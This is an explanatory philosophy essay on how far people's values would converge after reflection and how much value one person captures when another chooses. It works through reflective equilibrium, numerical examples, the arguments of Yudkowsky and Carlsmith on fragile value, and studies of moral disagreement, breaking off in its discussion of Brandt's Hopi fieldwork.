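# How similar people's values would be after reflection, and whether one person's can stand in for another's

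## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral philosophers have long asked how much people would still disagree about what matters if they all knew more, understood each other and thought for longer. The answer matters in practice because it affects whether the values one person would reach in that way are any guide to someone else's. Both questions are hard to test because they concern hypothetical people, but they start from ordinary disputes.

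Anna thinks the law should let doctors end the life of a dying patient who asks for it, and Ben thinks it should not. We can't tell from this alone why they disagree.

They may disagree because they expect different consequences. Ben expects that once euthanasia is legal, relatives and hospitals will pressure old and disabled patients to choose it, while Anna expects the safeguards to prevent this. Neither wants anyone to be pressured into dying. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, gives euthanasia as its example of a moral disagreement that may stem from different beliefs about the consequences for society. Or they may mean different things by "euthanasia". If Anna means a lethal injection for a competent adult who has asked repeatedly, and Ben means any deliberate ending of a patient's life, even when the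 patient cannot ask, they might find that they agree once they compare specific cases.

Ben may also have made a reasoning error. Suppose he argues that euthanasia is wrong because any choice that shortens a patient's life is wrong, but accepts that a competent adult may refuse a ventilator. His premise implies that the refusal is wrong too. Forethought calls such errors "transparent" because the person making one can see it once someone points it out. Ben would then have to drop the argument, though he might well find a better one for the same conclusion.

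Self-interest is a less clear case. Anna, for example, might stand to inherit from an aunt with a long illness. If that prospect biases her judgement of what is right without her noticing, she has made a mistake that she would presumably want to correct. But if she knows what she is doing and just wants the money, more information will not bring her and her aunt to want the same thing.

Anna and Ben may also have different basic values. Ben believes that a human life has a worth that its owner has no right to destroy. Anna believes that a life has only the worth it has to the person living it. They could agree on every forecast and every definition and still vote differently. Their disagreement would then be fundamental, meaning it would remain even if both had the same facts, understood each other and reasoned without error. *Ideal Disagreement* (2010), a short essay in moral philosophy,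 draws a similar distinction between "non-ideal" disagreements, in which the parties can presume that one of them has made a mistake that argument could reveal, and ideal disagreements, in which they cannot.

Several of these explanations can be partly true of the same two people. Anna and Ben's own accounts of which ones apply aren't reliable, because a person may defend a view with a prediction but keep the view even if the prediction failed.

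### Values and preferences

A preference ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. A value is something a person cares about and stands by when she thinks about it, such as honesty. If a smoker lights up while wishing he did not want to, he prefers smoking to abstaining but does not value it.

EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* defines instrumental value as the value a thing has through its effects on other things; money is the usual example. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, as many people think freedom from agony does. Philosophers often call this "intrinsic" value, and Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, list "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the phrases for the same idea. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, explain why some philosophers want two terms: a thing has intrinsic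 value if its value depends on its internal properties, but a person might value something for its own sake because of its history. For example, someone might treasure a letter handwritten by a dead friend but not want a perfect forgery with the same ink and words. "Final" is therefore the safer term for what a person ultimately wants, whatever makes her want it.

Preferences also differ in whose situation they concern. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, call a preference other-regarding if it does not depend on any effect that its holder expects the outcome to have on herself. Parents' wish for their children to be happy is an example, since they would want it even if they were never going to find out. Other-regarding preferences can also be malicious. On this definition, a soldier who wants the enemy dead so that his side can take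 their land has a self-regarding preference, while one who hates them so much that he wants them to suffer, at no gain to himself, has an other-regarding one.

A self-referring value is one that mentions its holder. Forethought calls such values "indexical", a term from philosophy, and gives the example of hunger, where each person cares far more about escaping starvation herself than about others escaping it. Self-referring values need not be selfish. A mother who wants her own daughter to flourish long after the mother's death cares about someone else, but her value is self-referring because it picks out the daughter as hers. This matters for any claim that two people share their values, because two mothers who each want "my daughter" to get the only scholarship have the same attitude, described in the same words, but want incompatible outcomes.

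### From considered judgements to reflective values

Reflective equilibrium is the most widely used account of how a person should reflect on their values. Nelson Goodman first described the procedure, applying it to logic. People test rules of inference against the particular inferences they accept, correct the inferences in light of the rules, and stop when the two agree. John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it.

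According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the process usually begins with considered judgements. For Rawls, these are judgements a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose by the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain her judgements and extend to new cases. Suppose she judges that a doctor may switch off a ventilator at a patient's request but may not give a lethal injection at a patient's request. The principle that a competent patient's informed wish settles the matter fits her judgement about the ventilator but conflicts with her judgement about the injection. She can either accept the injection or keep her judgement and change the principle, by adding that killing is worse than letting die. If somebody then argues that both doctors foresee the same death, act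 on the same request and have the same motive, she may no longer find the addition convincing and have to revise her views again.

A person reaches a narrow equilibrium if she stops once her principles fit her initial judgements, with only small corrections. Another encyclopedia article titled *Reflective Equilibrium* identifies this as the point where Goodman and Rawls differ. Rawls requires her to go on and weigh rival theories, with the philosophical arguments for and against them. The result is a wide equilibrium, which in principle takes in every relevant argument, though nobody has ever achieved this. Any starting point is open to revision. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points" and allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically.

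Rawls did not claim that such an equilibrium proves much. He granted that one person might have more than one equilibrium available and that the course of her reflection could affect where she ended up, and he called the method "a kind of psychology". Richard Brandt raised a stronger objection, that firmly believing something at the outset is no evidence for it, so a coherent set of such beliefs may be no more than a coherent fiction. Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process and not from the starting beliefs. They concede that someone who begins with an unshakeable commitment to random killing might keep it to the end, and compare him to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable findings. This comparison may be enough to defend the method, but its defenders have still granted that where people finish can depend on where they start,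 which matters more to anyone hoping that reflection will bring people together.

Reflective equilibrium, as Rawls used it, deals with judgements about right, wrong and justice. Reflectively endorsed values, or reflective values for short, cover more: whatever a person would value after a process of learning and thinking that she accepts as a good one. The process may include experiences, new facts and lengths of time that no actual philosopher has had. A reflection procedure specifies what she learns, how long she has, who argues with her, and which changes of mind count as improvements. People will not all choose the same procedure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine some who would want to become much cleverer and then spend millions of years in philosophical discussion, and others who would rather keep their present moral intuitions and just learn more about how the world is. "What she would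 value after reflection" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the procedure, which is difficult to do.

Most people may not care what they would value in such conditions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that most would want to act on the preferences they would have after idealised reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea senseless, expect their views not to change, or regard their idealised selves as undesirably alien. Neither offers survey evidence, so both claims are best read as guesses. Whichever is right, a person may have reflective values in the hypothetical sense, but she might not act on them.

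### What could make a value correct

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Antirealists deny that such truths exist. Many still want to allow for moral mistakes, but the simplest form of subjectivism leaves very little room for them. If an outcome is better just because Anna now prefers it, she can hardly be wrong about what is better.

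Idealising subjectivism is an attempt to make that room. On this view, a person ought to value whatever an idealised version of her would value after the right sort of reflection. Anna's present attitudes can then fall short of a standard that comes from her own psychology. As Forethought notes, philosophers sometimes classify such views as a weaker kind of realism, but they are antirealist under the definition above because they make moral truth depend on someone's attitudes.

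A realist may well agree with a subjectivist that ideally informed people would all value kindness. But the realist thinks they would value it because it is good, while the subjectivist thinks it is good, relative to each of them, because they would value it.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether people agree now is a separate question from whether they would agree after reflection, and both are separate from whether the view they came to share would be correct. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than people tend to think.

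Today, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters in a life and someone who thinks that only satisfying preferences matters will both vote for a new hospital, because good health serves both ends. Forethought argues that this sort of agreement would break down as people became more able to get exactly what they want, since the most pleasant possible life and the life with the most satisfied preferences may be very different. Rawls's later political philosophy also relies on people reaching the same conclusions for different reasons. He hoped that believers in different religions and moral doctrines would each accept the same liberal principles on their own grounds, and so agree about the constitution while still disagreeing about the purpose of life.

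Present disagreement is also inconclusive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, nihilists, relativists and others cite moral disagreement as evidence against realism, while some writers have used it to support realism. The argument against realism surely needs disagreements that would survive reflection, so Anna and Ben don't support it if they differ only in their forecasts.

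If reflection led everyone to the same view, which is called convergence, a realist could still ask whether that view was true. Most people recoil from pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Peter Singer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes this reaction to emotional responses that evolved when people could kill only at close quarters. If he is right, everyone might keep that judgement even after a great deal of thinking, for reasons unrelated to its truth. An idealising subjectivist has less left to ask, because the correct view for Anna is whatever she would value after the right reflection. If she and Ben would reach different values, each would be right by their own standard.

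Forethought also treats motivation separately. A person can become convinced that he ought to give to charity and still not give. For the same reason, a population that converged on the correct view might do very little about it.

### What depends on the answer

A daughter whose father is unconscious has to tell the doctors whether to continue treatment. She first follows any wishes he expressed. If those don't settle the question, she is likely to ask what she would want in his place. To the extent that she relies on her own considered answer, she is using her reflective values as a proxy, an estimate of his. Parents who leave money to their children without conditions, and voters who leave a decision to a later parliament, rely on a similar view, even if they have never stated it.

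Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether it is worth keeping humanity alive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. They answer that leaving the choice to them is worthwhile only if their values overlap with what ours would be on reflection. The overlap need not be complete. If we care only about X, and our descendants care equally about X, Y and Z, they may still produce more X than we could, because they know much more. But leaving the decision to others helps least when the danger is greatest, because the agents who would do the most harm by our standards are unlikely to hold back for our sake.

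How widely we can safely hand over decisions depends on whose values would converge after reflection. There are three broad hypotheses: nearly all reflective agents would agree, including aliens and artificial minds; humans would agree with each other but not with other kinds of agents; or even humans would not agree with each other. Forethought thinks the second hypothesis is commonly held but less plausible than it looks. It also accepts that if values barely converged, a person who wanted the future to go well by her own considered values would have an argument for seeking power herself. It still advises acting mainly on the assumption that convergence is broad, chiefly because it expects a person's efforts to achieve more if that is true.

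## What it means for two people's values to be similar

Whether we can safely leave a decision to someone else depends partly on how similar her values are to ours, but people use "similar" in several ways. Anna and Ben might care about the same kinds of thing, rank the options they meet in daily life in the same order, or want the same outcome when they are free to bring about anything they like. They could be similar in one of these ways and very different in the others.

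### Lists, rankings and best outcomes

Suppose Anna and Ben each list what they care about for its own sake, and both lists contain happiness, knowledge, friendship and fairness. We would still know little about how similar their values are, because the lists leave out how much happiness Ben would give up for some knowledge, and whether Anna sees any worth in the happiness of a person whose beliefs about her own life are all false. If both lists include "my family's safety", the two entries name different things, because this value is self-referring and each person means their own family.

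Rankings are more informative, because choosing between options forces people to trade one good against another. But everyday choices rarely involve sharp trade-offs. Good health helps with most goals, so Anna and Ben could agree on thousands of decisions about hospitals and vaccines without discovering that Anna cares mostly about happiness and Ben mostly about knowledge.

A person's best outcome is the one she would bring about if she were limited only by what is possible with the resources available. Hardly anyone gets near it, so it matters little for most purposes, but it matters a great deal if we want to know how someone would use a large amount of power. Knowing that Ben's best outcome differs from Anna's doesn't tell us how bad she would find his. She might think it nearly as good as her own, or worthless.

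### The share of value captured

The share of value captured measures that loss. It is the value one person places on the outcome another would choose, divided by the value she places on her own best achievable outcome. If U_A stands for the value Anna places on an outcome, her share when Ben chooses is

U_A(Ben's choice) / U_A(Anna's choice)

If they would choose the same outcome, her share is 100%. If his choice is worth nothing to her, it is zero.

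As an example of how the measure behaves, Anna and Ben have a budget of one unit to divide between two goods, x and y, such as happiness and knowledge. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of how much real people differ.

| How Anna values a mix | How Ben values a mix | Ben's choice of x and y | Anna's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6x + 0.4y | 0.4x + 0.6y | 0 and 1 | 67% |
| 0.6√x + 0.4√y | 0.4√x + 0.6√y | 0.31 and 0.69 | 92% |
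| √(xy) | x^0.9 × y^0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 60% |
| √(xy) | x | 1 and 0 | 0% |

If Anna's and Ben's values are linear, each extra unit of a good is worth as much to them as the one before, so each would spend the whole budget on their favourite good. Anna would buy only x, which is worth 0.6 to her. Ben would buy only y, which is worth 0.4 to her. Ben's choice would therefore give Anna 67% (0.4/0.6) of the value she would get from her own.

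With square roots, each additional unit of a good is worth less than the last, so Anna and Ben now both want some of each good. Anna prefers a 69 to 31 split, and Ben prefers 31 to 69. Their weights haven't changed, but Ben's preferred split now gives Anna 92% of the value she would get from her own.

When Anna values the square root of xy, the goods multiply, so neither is any use to her without the other. Happiness and knowledge would work like this for someone who thought that ignorant happiness and joyless knowledge were both worthless. Anna would split the budget equally. Ben, whose exponents are 0.9 for x and 0.1 for y, would spend nine tenths of it on x, which would give Anna 60% of the value she would get from an equal split. If Ben cared only about x, he would buy no y, and Anna would get nothing of value.

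With linear values, Anna and Ben rank the ways of spending the budget in opposite orders, because every shift towards x pleases her and displeases him. A survey that asked them to rank the mixes would find complete disagreement, yet she still captures two thirds of the value. The measure can also differ depending on who chooses. When Ben cares only about x, his choice gives Anna nothing, but her equal split would give him half the value of his best option. So Ben may be able to safely trust Anna with the budget even when she can't safely trust him.

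The ratio is also undefined until we choose a zero point. Even if we know all of Anna's preferences, including those between gambles, we can represent them with numbers that start from any zero, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures. The 67% above takes zero to be an unspent budget. If we also count ten units of value that already exist and that neither of them can affect, her share becomes 10.4/10.6, or 98%. If we put zero at the worst way of spending the budget, her share is 0%. Her preferences are the same in all three cases. An unspent budget is usually the sensible zero, since we want to know what the resources are worth to Anna if Ben spends them. Her share can then be negative, if he would spend them on something she thinks is worse than leaving them unspent.

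### Parallel, orthogonal and anti-parallel values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use terms from geometry to describe how two agents' values can relate. The values are parallel if they agree exactly, orthogonal if each agent values things that the other regards as neutral, and anti-parallel if one sees value exactly where the other sees disvalue. These are points on a spectrum, and most pairs will fall somewhere in between.

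With square-root values, if Anna's and Ben's weights are drawn as arrows, Anna's share is exactly the cosine of the angle between them. Anna's arrow goes 0.6 along and 0.4 up, and Ben's goes 0.4 along and 0.6 up. The angle is about 23 degrees, so her share is 0.92. If Anna valued only x and Ben only y, the arrows would meet at a right angle and her share would be zero. The rule doesn't hold for other kinds of value, such as the multiplying goods.

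Brauner and Grosse-Holz use these terms to ask how future agents' other-regarding preferences will relate to the ones we would have on reflection. They think orthogonal preferences are far more likely than anti-parallel ones, because there are many more ways for preferences to be different than to be exactly opposite. For example, if we would come to want a certain class of beings to be free, future agents may well not care about those beings, but it would be strange if they specifically wanted them to be unfree.

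This argument is persuasive for agents whose values have nothing to do with ours. It is weaker for two humans, who mostly care about the same things but sometimes disagree about whether those things are good or bad. If Anna thinks a murderer's suffering is bad and Ben thinks it is good because the murderer deserves it, their values are opposed on that point, and the size of the space of possible preferences is irrelevant to that. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic and vengeful preferences exist today. They judge that the large majority of people's preferences about others are positive, but admit that this is hard to quantify.

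Orthogonal values can still lead to conflict. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare conservationists, who want to preserve ecosystems, with people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Conservationists don't want animals to suffer, and the other group doesn't object to ecosystems as such, but the two may well want opposite things done with a forest. They still have much more room to compromise than they would if one group wanted the suffering itself. For example, they could agree to manage the ecosystem so that its animals suffer less.

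Indifference can also do great harm through side effects. People who buy factory-farmed meat have no wish for the animals to suffer, but the animals suffer anyway. So if Ben's values are orthogonal to Anna's, we can't assume her share is zero. It will be negative if the easiest way to get what he wants produces a lot of what she thinks is bad.

### Why everyday agreement may not last

In the worked example, a larger budget doesn't change the shares, because all the amounts grow in proportion. The shares change when the range of mixes that Ben can choose from changes.

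Take the case in which Ben cares only about x and Anna needs both goods. Suppose that law, habit and other people's wishes keep x between 40% and 60% of spending. Ben spends the maximum 60% on x, which gives Anna 98% of her best. If he can spend up to 90% on x, she gets 60% of her best. At 99% she gets 20%, and with no limit she gets nothing. Someone who had seen only his choices within the narrow range would reasonably have concluded that his values were nearly as good as Anna's by her standards.

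Removing the limits is less harmful when the goods add up linearly. Anna's share is 92% within the narrow range and falls to 67% when Ben can choose freely. So two people who get on equally well with Anna today might treat her very differently if they had unlimited discretion.

In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point about happiness and morality. People with different models of happiness can agree about which of their neighbours is happier but disagree about extreme cases. He thinks the same is true of moral systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Alexander's examples in *An even deeper atheism*. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. At the extreme, in Alexander's caricature, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats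 on heroin, the believer has everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-follower makes everyone a libertarian. Alexander compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map, so a passenger needs to know which line she is on only if she travels beyond the shared stops.

His explanation is that people built all these systems to fit the same familiar cases. The systems can still disagree about unfamiliar cases, just as two curves drawn through the same points can be far apart soon after the last one. This is a good reason to expect moral theories to diverge, but people may diverge less, because Alexander's examples compare theories whose holders have stopped correcting them. Few people who call themselves utilitarians would want the rats. Someone who found that her theory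 recommended them might well revise it, as reflective equilibrium allows, and a believer who objected to the cubes could do the same.

### Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Without that inheritance, he expects a dull future whose loss we wouldn't mourn. He doesn't object to a future full of strange beings whose pleasures we couldn't understand.

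Yudkowsky supports this with thought experiments about powerful minds that have all but one part of human values. A mind without boredom might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another might want the feelings people most enjoy but not care whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but not value conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He isn't sure this last case is possible.

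Yudkowsky argues that such a mind would not notice a mistake, because by its own standards it has made none. An efficient agent has some reason to explore, but once it has explored enough, it does best by repeating the best option it has found. He thinks humans want constant novelty because of the particular way we evolved, and that other minds need not want it. Improving human values also requires a standard of what is better, and he thinks only human brains contain the one we would accept.

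People who repeat his claim often leave out a limit he put on it. He wrote, "Not every single blow will shatter all value". In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with it. This requires much less than a detailed copy of human morality, since an alien with all three could still have the wrong views about property, sex and death.

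In all his examples, Yudkowsky treats values as goods that multiply. The discoveries are worth nothing without consciousness, and the bliss is worth nothing without novelty, just as x was useless to Anna without y. Suppose Anna cares equally about ten goods, and Ben divides the resources while caring equally about only nine of them. If her values multiply, she gets nothing, but if they add up, with a square root for each good, she gets 95% of the value she would get by dividing the resources herself. The fragility of Anna's values therefore depends on how they combine, which a list of them would not show.

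Carlsmith says he is no fan of experience machines, which give their users wonderful experiences of a life that isn't real. But he thinks a universe full of bliss would be worth sacrificing a lot for if the alternative were a universe full of paperclips. So for him, pleasure keeps some of its value without contact with reality. Someone who agrees with him will think the future's value is less fragile than Yudkowsky does, even if both of them care about reality.

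### Extremal Goodhart

Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind the examples, and the closest one he finds is the extremal version of Goodhart's law. The law holds roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extremal version, this happens because they go beyond the cases in which the measure worked. For example, the sweeter fruits in a forest tend to be riper and more nourishing, but the sweetest food anyone could make is more or less pure sugar.

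The argument, applied to values, is that two sets of values may rank ordinary outcomes in much the same way, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where the correlation between the two sets breaks down. We should therefore expect the best outcome by one set to be about as good by the other as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing to most people.

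The argument depends mostly on its second step, which doesn't follow from the difference being small. Suppose Anna and Ben each assign a value to every possible outcome, their values for any outcome differ by at most 0.01, and Anna gives her favourite outcome a score of 1. Ben then scores that outcome at 0.99 or higher. He scores his own choice at least as high, so Anna must score it at 0.98 or higher. However powerful Ben is, she loses no more than 2%. A slight difference can destroy nearly all the value only if it is slight in familiar cases and large in others.

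Even when two people's values are imperfectly correlated, the outcomes that one rates extremely highly can still be very good by the other's values. Suppose Anna and Ben rate a huge number of outcomes, their ratings jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, and zero is the average outcome. Anna's expected rating of any outcome is then 0.9 times Ben's, even for the outcomes he rates highest. If he picks his favourite out of a hundred outcomes, she can expect 90% of what she would have got by picking for herself, and the same is true if he picks out of a billion. Their favourites will almost certainly differ, but Anna can expect to do better when Ben searches through more outcomes.

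The result changes if the differences between their ratings are usually tiny but occasionally enormous. Suppose Anna's ratings still follow a bell curve, and each of Ben's ratings is hers plus an error unrelated to what she values. As Ben searches more outcomes, it becomes more likely that his favourite came top because of an enormous error, and Anna's expected share falls towards zero, as the extremal argument implies.

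So the argument holds under one assumption about how two people's values differ and fails under others. Carlsmith himself says that it is not airtight and that someone would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offers evidence about which assumption is true of two human beings. The argument fails in Yudkowsky's examples, because a missing value makes almost no difference to everyday choices but an enormous difference to what someone would do with a galaxy.

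### Carlsmith's deeper atheism

Yudkowsky applied his argument to minds that don't inherit human values, especially artificial ones. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Carlsmith asks why the argument wouldn't also apply to humans. If extreme optimisation for slightly different values produces something worthless, and each person's values differ slightly from everyone else's even after reflection, then a future optimised by almost any other human would be worthless to Anna, just as one optimised by a paperclip maximiser would be.

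Some human disagreements resemble Yudkowsky's thought experiments. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life in an experience machine. If they would still accept it on reflection, they lack values whose loss, according to Yudkowsky, would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, often read the same blogs and think in the same style. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. After reflection, even classical utilitarians might disagree about which exact state is the best pleasure, an example Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman.

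The same result follows more simply from ordinary partiality. If Bob and Sally each want the good life for themselves, neither would get much from a universe arranged by the other.

Carlsmith doubts that human values would develop much more predictably under reflection than an AI's. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first artificial minds to be tangles of makeshift parts whose final goals depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes people quite well. If there are no moral truths to correct them, as Yudkowsky's antirealism implies, a person who makes her values consistent has only her starting point and the demand for consistency to guide her, and many different sets of values would meet that demand.

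Carlsmith calls the resulting attitude a deeper atheism because it extends Yudkowsky's distrust of AIs to humans. Yudkowsky has some faith in humans, but the deeper atheist trusts only herself with the future, and only as she is now, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Carlsmith doesn't recommend this view and says it isn't Yudkowsky's. He wants to show what follows from a set of familiar assumptions unless someone rejects one of them or adds a fact about humans that softens the conclusion.

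If people came to nearly the same values on reflection, the differences that the argument depends on would disappear. Carlsmith calls this convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans do have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for their values to converge. His complaint is fair, but it is only about missing evidence, and it applies equally to anyone who asserts that humans would end up far apart.

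### How much the conclusion depends on its assumptions

The argument could also fail without any convergence, if people's values differ only in slight, harmless ways. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares values with faces. Computer systems that learn to generate faces make mistakes, but nearly all the results look like faces. A face without a nose wouldn't, but the systems don't leave out noses. Grace's comparison was about AI, but it also applies to people. Ben learned his values from much the same kind of life as Anna, so he is perhaps more likely to weigh shared concerns differently than to lack one entirely, and different weights do much less damage. In the example where the goods multiply, if Ben's exponents are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, Anna gets 98%.

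This is reassuring about most pairs of people, though not about Carlsmith's friends. From Yudkowsky's point of view, someone who sees nothing wrong with an experience machine is missing an essential part of human values.

One person's values might also stand in better for another's if both people's values saturate, meaning that having more of a thing eventually adds nothing. Suppose Anna and Ben can each use only ten units of x and ten of y. With a budget of twenty units, Ben buys ten of each, which gives Anna everything she wants even if he cares far more about y. Personal wants probably saturate, since one person can only eat so many meals or live in so many houses. Someone with a galaxy might satisfy his own wants and his family's with a tiny part of it and use the rest for more impartial ends.

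Carlsmith regards this hope as another convenient hypothesis, and he asks why people couldn't then build AIs with values that saturate. Also, if Ben's selfish wants saturate but his ideals don't, his ideals determine what happens to nearly all the resources. He may differ most from Anna in his ideals, since classical and negative utilitarians want much the same things for themselves.

The argument also assumes that somebody will optimise extremely hard, with nobody able to object. Carlsmith points out that people have never normally lived together this way. We don't know what our neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, and we don't need to know, because we rely on checks and balances, incentives and laws. He therefore thinks much of the problem concerns the balance of power rather than values.

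Anna can do much better when power is divided than when one person holds all of it. Suppose Ben wants only x, a third person, Cara, wants only y, and they divide the budget equally. Anna, who wants both, would get nothing if either were in sole charge, but the equal division is as good for her as her best possible outcome. This only works if she cares about the total amounts of x and y. If she wants happiness and knowledge together in the same lives, she gets nothing, because Ben's half contains happy people who know nothing and Cara's contains knowledgeable people who are never happy. Carlsmith similarly warns that in a world of many AIs with different goals, where one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, adding more such AIs doesn't produce anything a human would care about.

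So far we have assumed that Ben is indifferent to Anna herself. Many people care, at least somewhat, about others getting what they want, and even a little of this concern makes a difference. Suppose Ben values x but also gives Anna's own measure of value a tenth as much weight. He would then spend about a quarter of one percent of the budget on y, and Anna's share would rise from nothing to 10%. If the weight were a half, she would get 45%. We should not take much comfort from the exact figures, but most humans give some weight to what someone else values, unlike a paperclip maximiser.

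Carlsmith's own view of other people is much milder than the argument he sets out. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, both in not killing everyone and in making the future pleasant to live in. He also advises against dwelling on how much we would like the universe another person would create as its sole ruler, because that is an extremely high standard. He doesn't estimate what share of the value other people would capture, and "better than paperclips" could mean anything from a few percent to nearly all of it.

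Matthew Barnett, in a reply to Carlsmith, objects that the argument may prove too much. He accepts that people are likely to be treated badly if every powerful agent is completely indifferent to them. But he suspects that the argument relies on a stronger claim, that each additional powerful agent with different values makes them worse off. If humans really have different values, the stronger claim implies that ordinary population growth is bad for each of us, since every birth reduces our relative power. Barnett doubts that he would be better off, in selfish terms, on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though he would have ten times the relative power. He also doubts that adding billions of AIs with roughly human abilities would make him worse off, provided that they aren't warlike, live as part of our culture and don't form a coalition against humans.

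The objection works against the claim that different values are harmful in themselves. A baker with no interest in Anna's ideals still sells her bread, and a larger population brings more trade and more inventions. But the objection doesn't apply to the case Carlsmith describes, in which one agent no longer needs to trade with anyone and decides alone what to do with everything. Barnett's comparison also works best for goods that everyone wants and that a larger population can produce more of, such as bread and medicine. If the supply of something is fixed, as it is with stars, each newcomer with different values leaves Anna with a smaller share of it.

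## Does moral disagreement come from facts, misunderstanding, bias or different values?

Carlsmith's argument requires people's values to differ even after reflection. People disagree a great deal now, but some philosophers think very little of this disagreement would survive reflection. Richard Boyd, a moral realist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, expects that agreement on non-moral questions would end almost all disagreement about the moral questions that come up in ordinary life. This is partly an empirical claim.

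### What would reveal the cause

Suppose Ben opposes euthanasia because he expects relatives to pressure patients. If he comes to believe that they won't, he should drop or at least soften his opposition. To show that this forecast explains his disagreement with Anna, someone has to change it and see whether his verdict changes too, since finding that their forecasts differ isn't enough.

Cecilia Wainryb used this kind of test in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments* (1991). She asked young people to judge acts such as a father spanking his child, then to judge them again supposing the facts were different. Those who accepted spanking often did so because they thought it taught children to behave, and many judged it differently when they supposed that it didn't. So a moral judgment can depend on a factual belief. The study doesn't show how many real disputes would be settled this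 way, because supposing something in an interview is much easier than giving up a belief.

If two people disagree only because they mean different things by the name of an act, they should agree once both hear the same detailed description of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of polygamy, which people accept in some societies and condemn in others. If each judgement is only about the speaker's own society, and conditions in the two societies differ, both judgements might follow from a shared principle. To confirm this, we would have to ask people in each society about polygamy under the other society's conditions. John Mackie, whose argument from disagreement against moral realism started much of the modern debate, mentioned this possibility but gave it little importance.

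If landlords and tenants disagree about rent control only because each side is biased by what it stands to lose, they should swap opinions when they swap roles, and people who neither own nor rent should agree with each other more than landlords and tenants do. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have suggested that self-interest may be why people disagree more about ethics than about subjects in which they have less at stake.

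We can't show that someone has reasoned badly just by pointing to a conclusion we dislike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we need evidence, apart from the disputed values, that the person has a cognitive impairment, and evidence that it helps to explain why they hold those values. The same standard is reasonable for an ordinary fallacy. Ben's bad argument about shortening life explains his opposition to euthanasia only if he would stop opposing it once he gave up the argument.

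Misreading the other side usually doesn't cause a disagreement, but it makes the disagreement look deeper than it is. Anna would favour legal euthanasia whether or not she understood Ben. But if she thinks he doesn't care how much patients suffer, when he cares a lot, she will overestimate how far apart their values are. We can test whether she misreads him by asking her to fill in a questionnaire as she thinks he would, then comparing her answers with his own.

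In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked 2,212 Americans about their moral concerns, having them answer either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People correctly believed that liberals cared more about compassion and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. But people on both sides exaggerated the size of these differences, even when describing their own side, and liberals were the least accurate. Correcting these mistakes would therefore narrow the apparent gap between the two groups without closing it. The comparison relies on people's reports of their own values, which may be more generous than the values they act on.

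### Duncker, Brandt and the Hopi

Karl Duncker, a German psychologist, thought that much moral disagreement comes from differences in what an act means to people. In *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), he argued that people judge an act as they understand it in their own circumstances, so members of two societies who seem to disagree about the same act may be judging different acts. One of his examples was lending at interest, which medieval moralists condemned and most modern ones accept. A medieval borrower was typically in need and spent the money on living expenses, whereas a modern firm borrows to make a profit and can pay the lender out of it. A person could consistently condemn making money from a neighbour's distress while accepting the commercial loan.

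The same reasoning applies to much grimmer customs. People in a society might kill their parents before the parents grow frail, because they believe that everyone spends the afterlife in the body they died in. They may be acting on the same concern for their parents that leads others to pay for a nursing home.

John Doris and Stephen Stich's essay *As a Matter of Fact* describes how Richard Brandt, the critic of reflective equilibrium, tried to find out whether some disagreements couldn't be explained this way. Brandt recognised that most ethnographies couldn't settle the question, because they gave little idea of how far a moral difference depended on religious or other factual beliefs. So he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published it in 1954.

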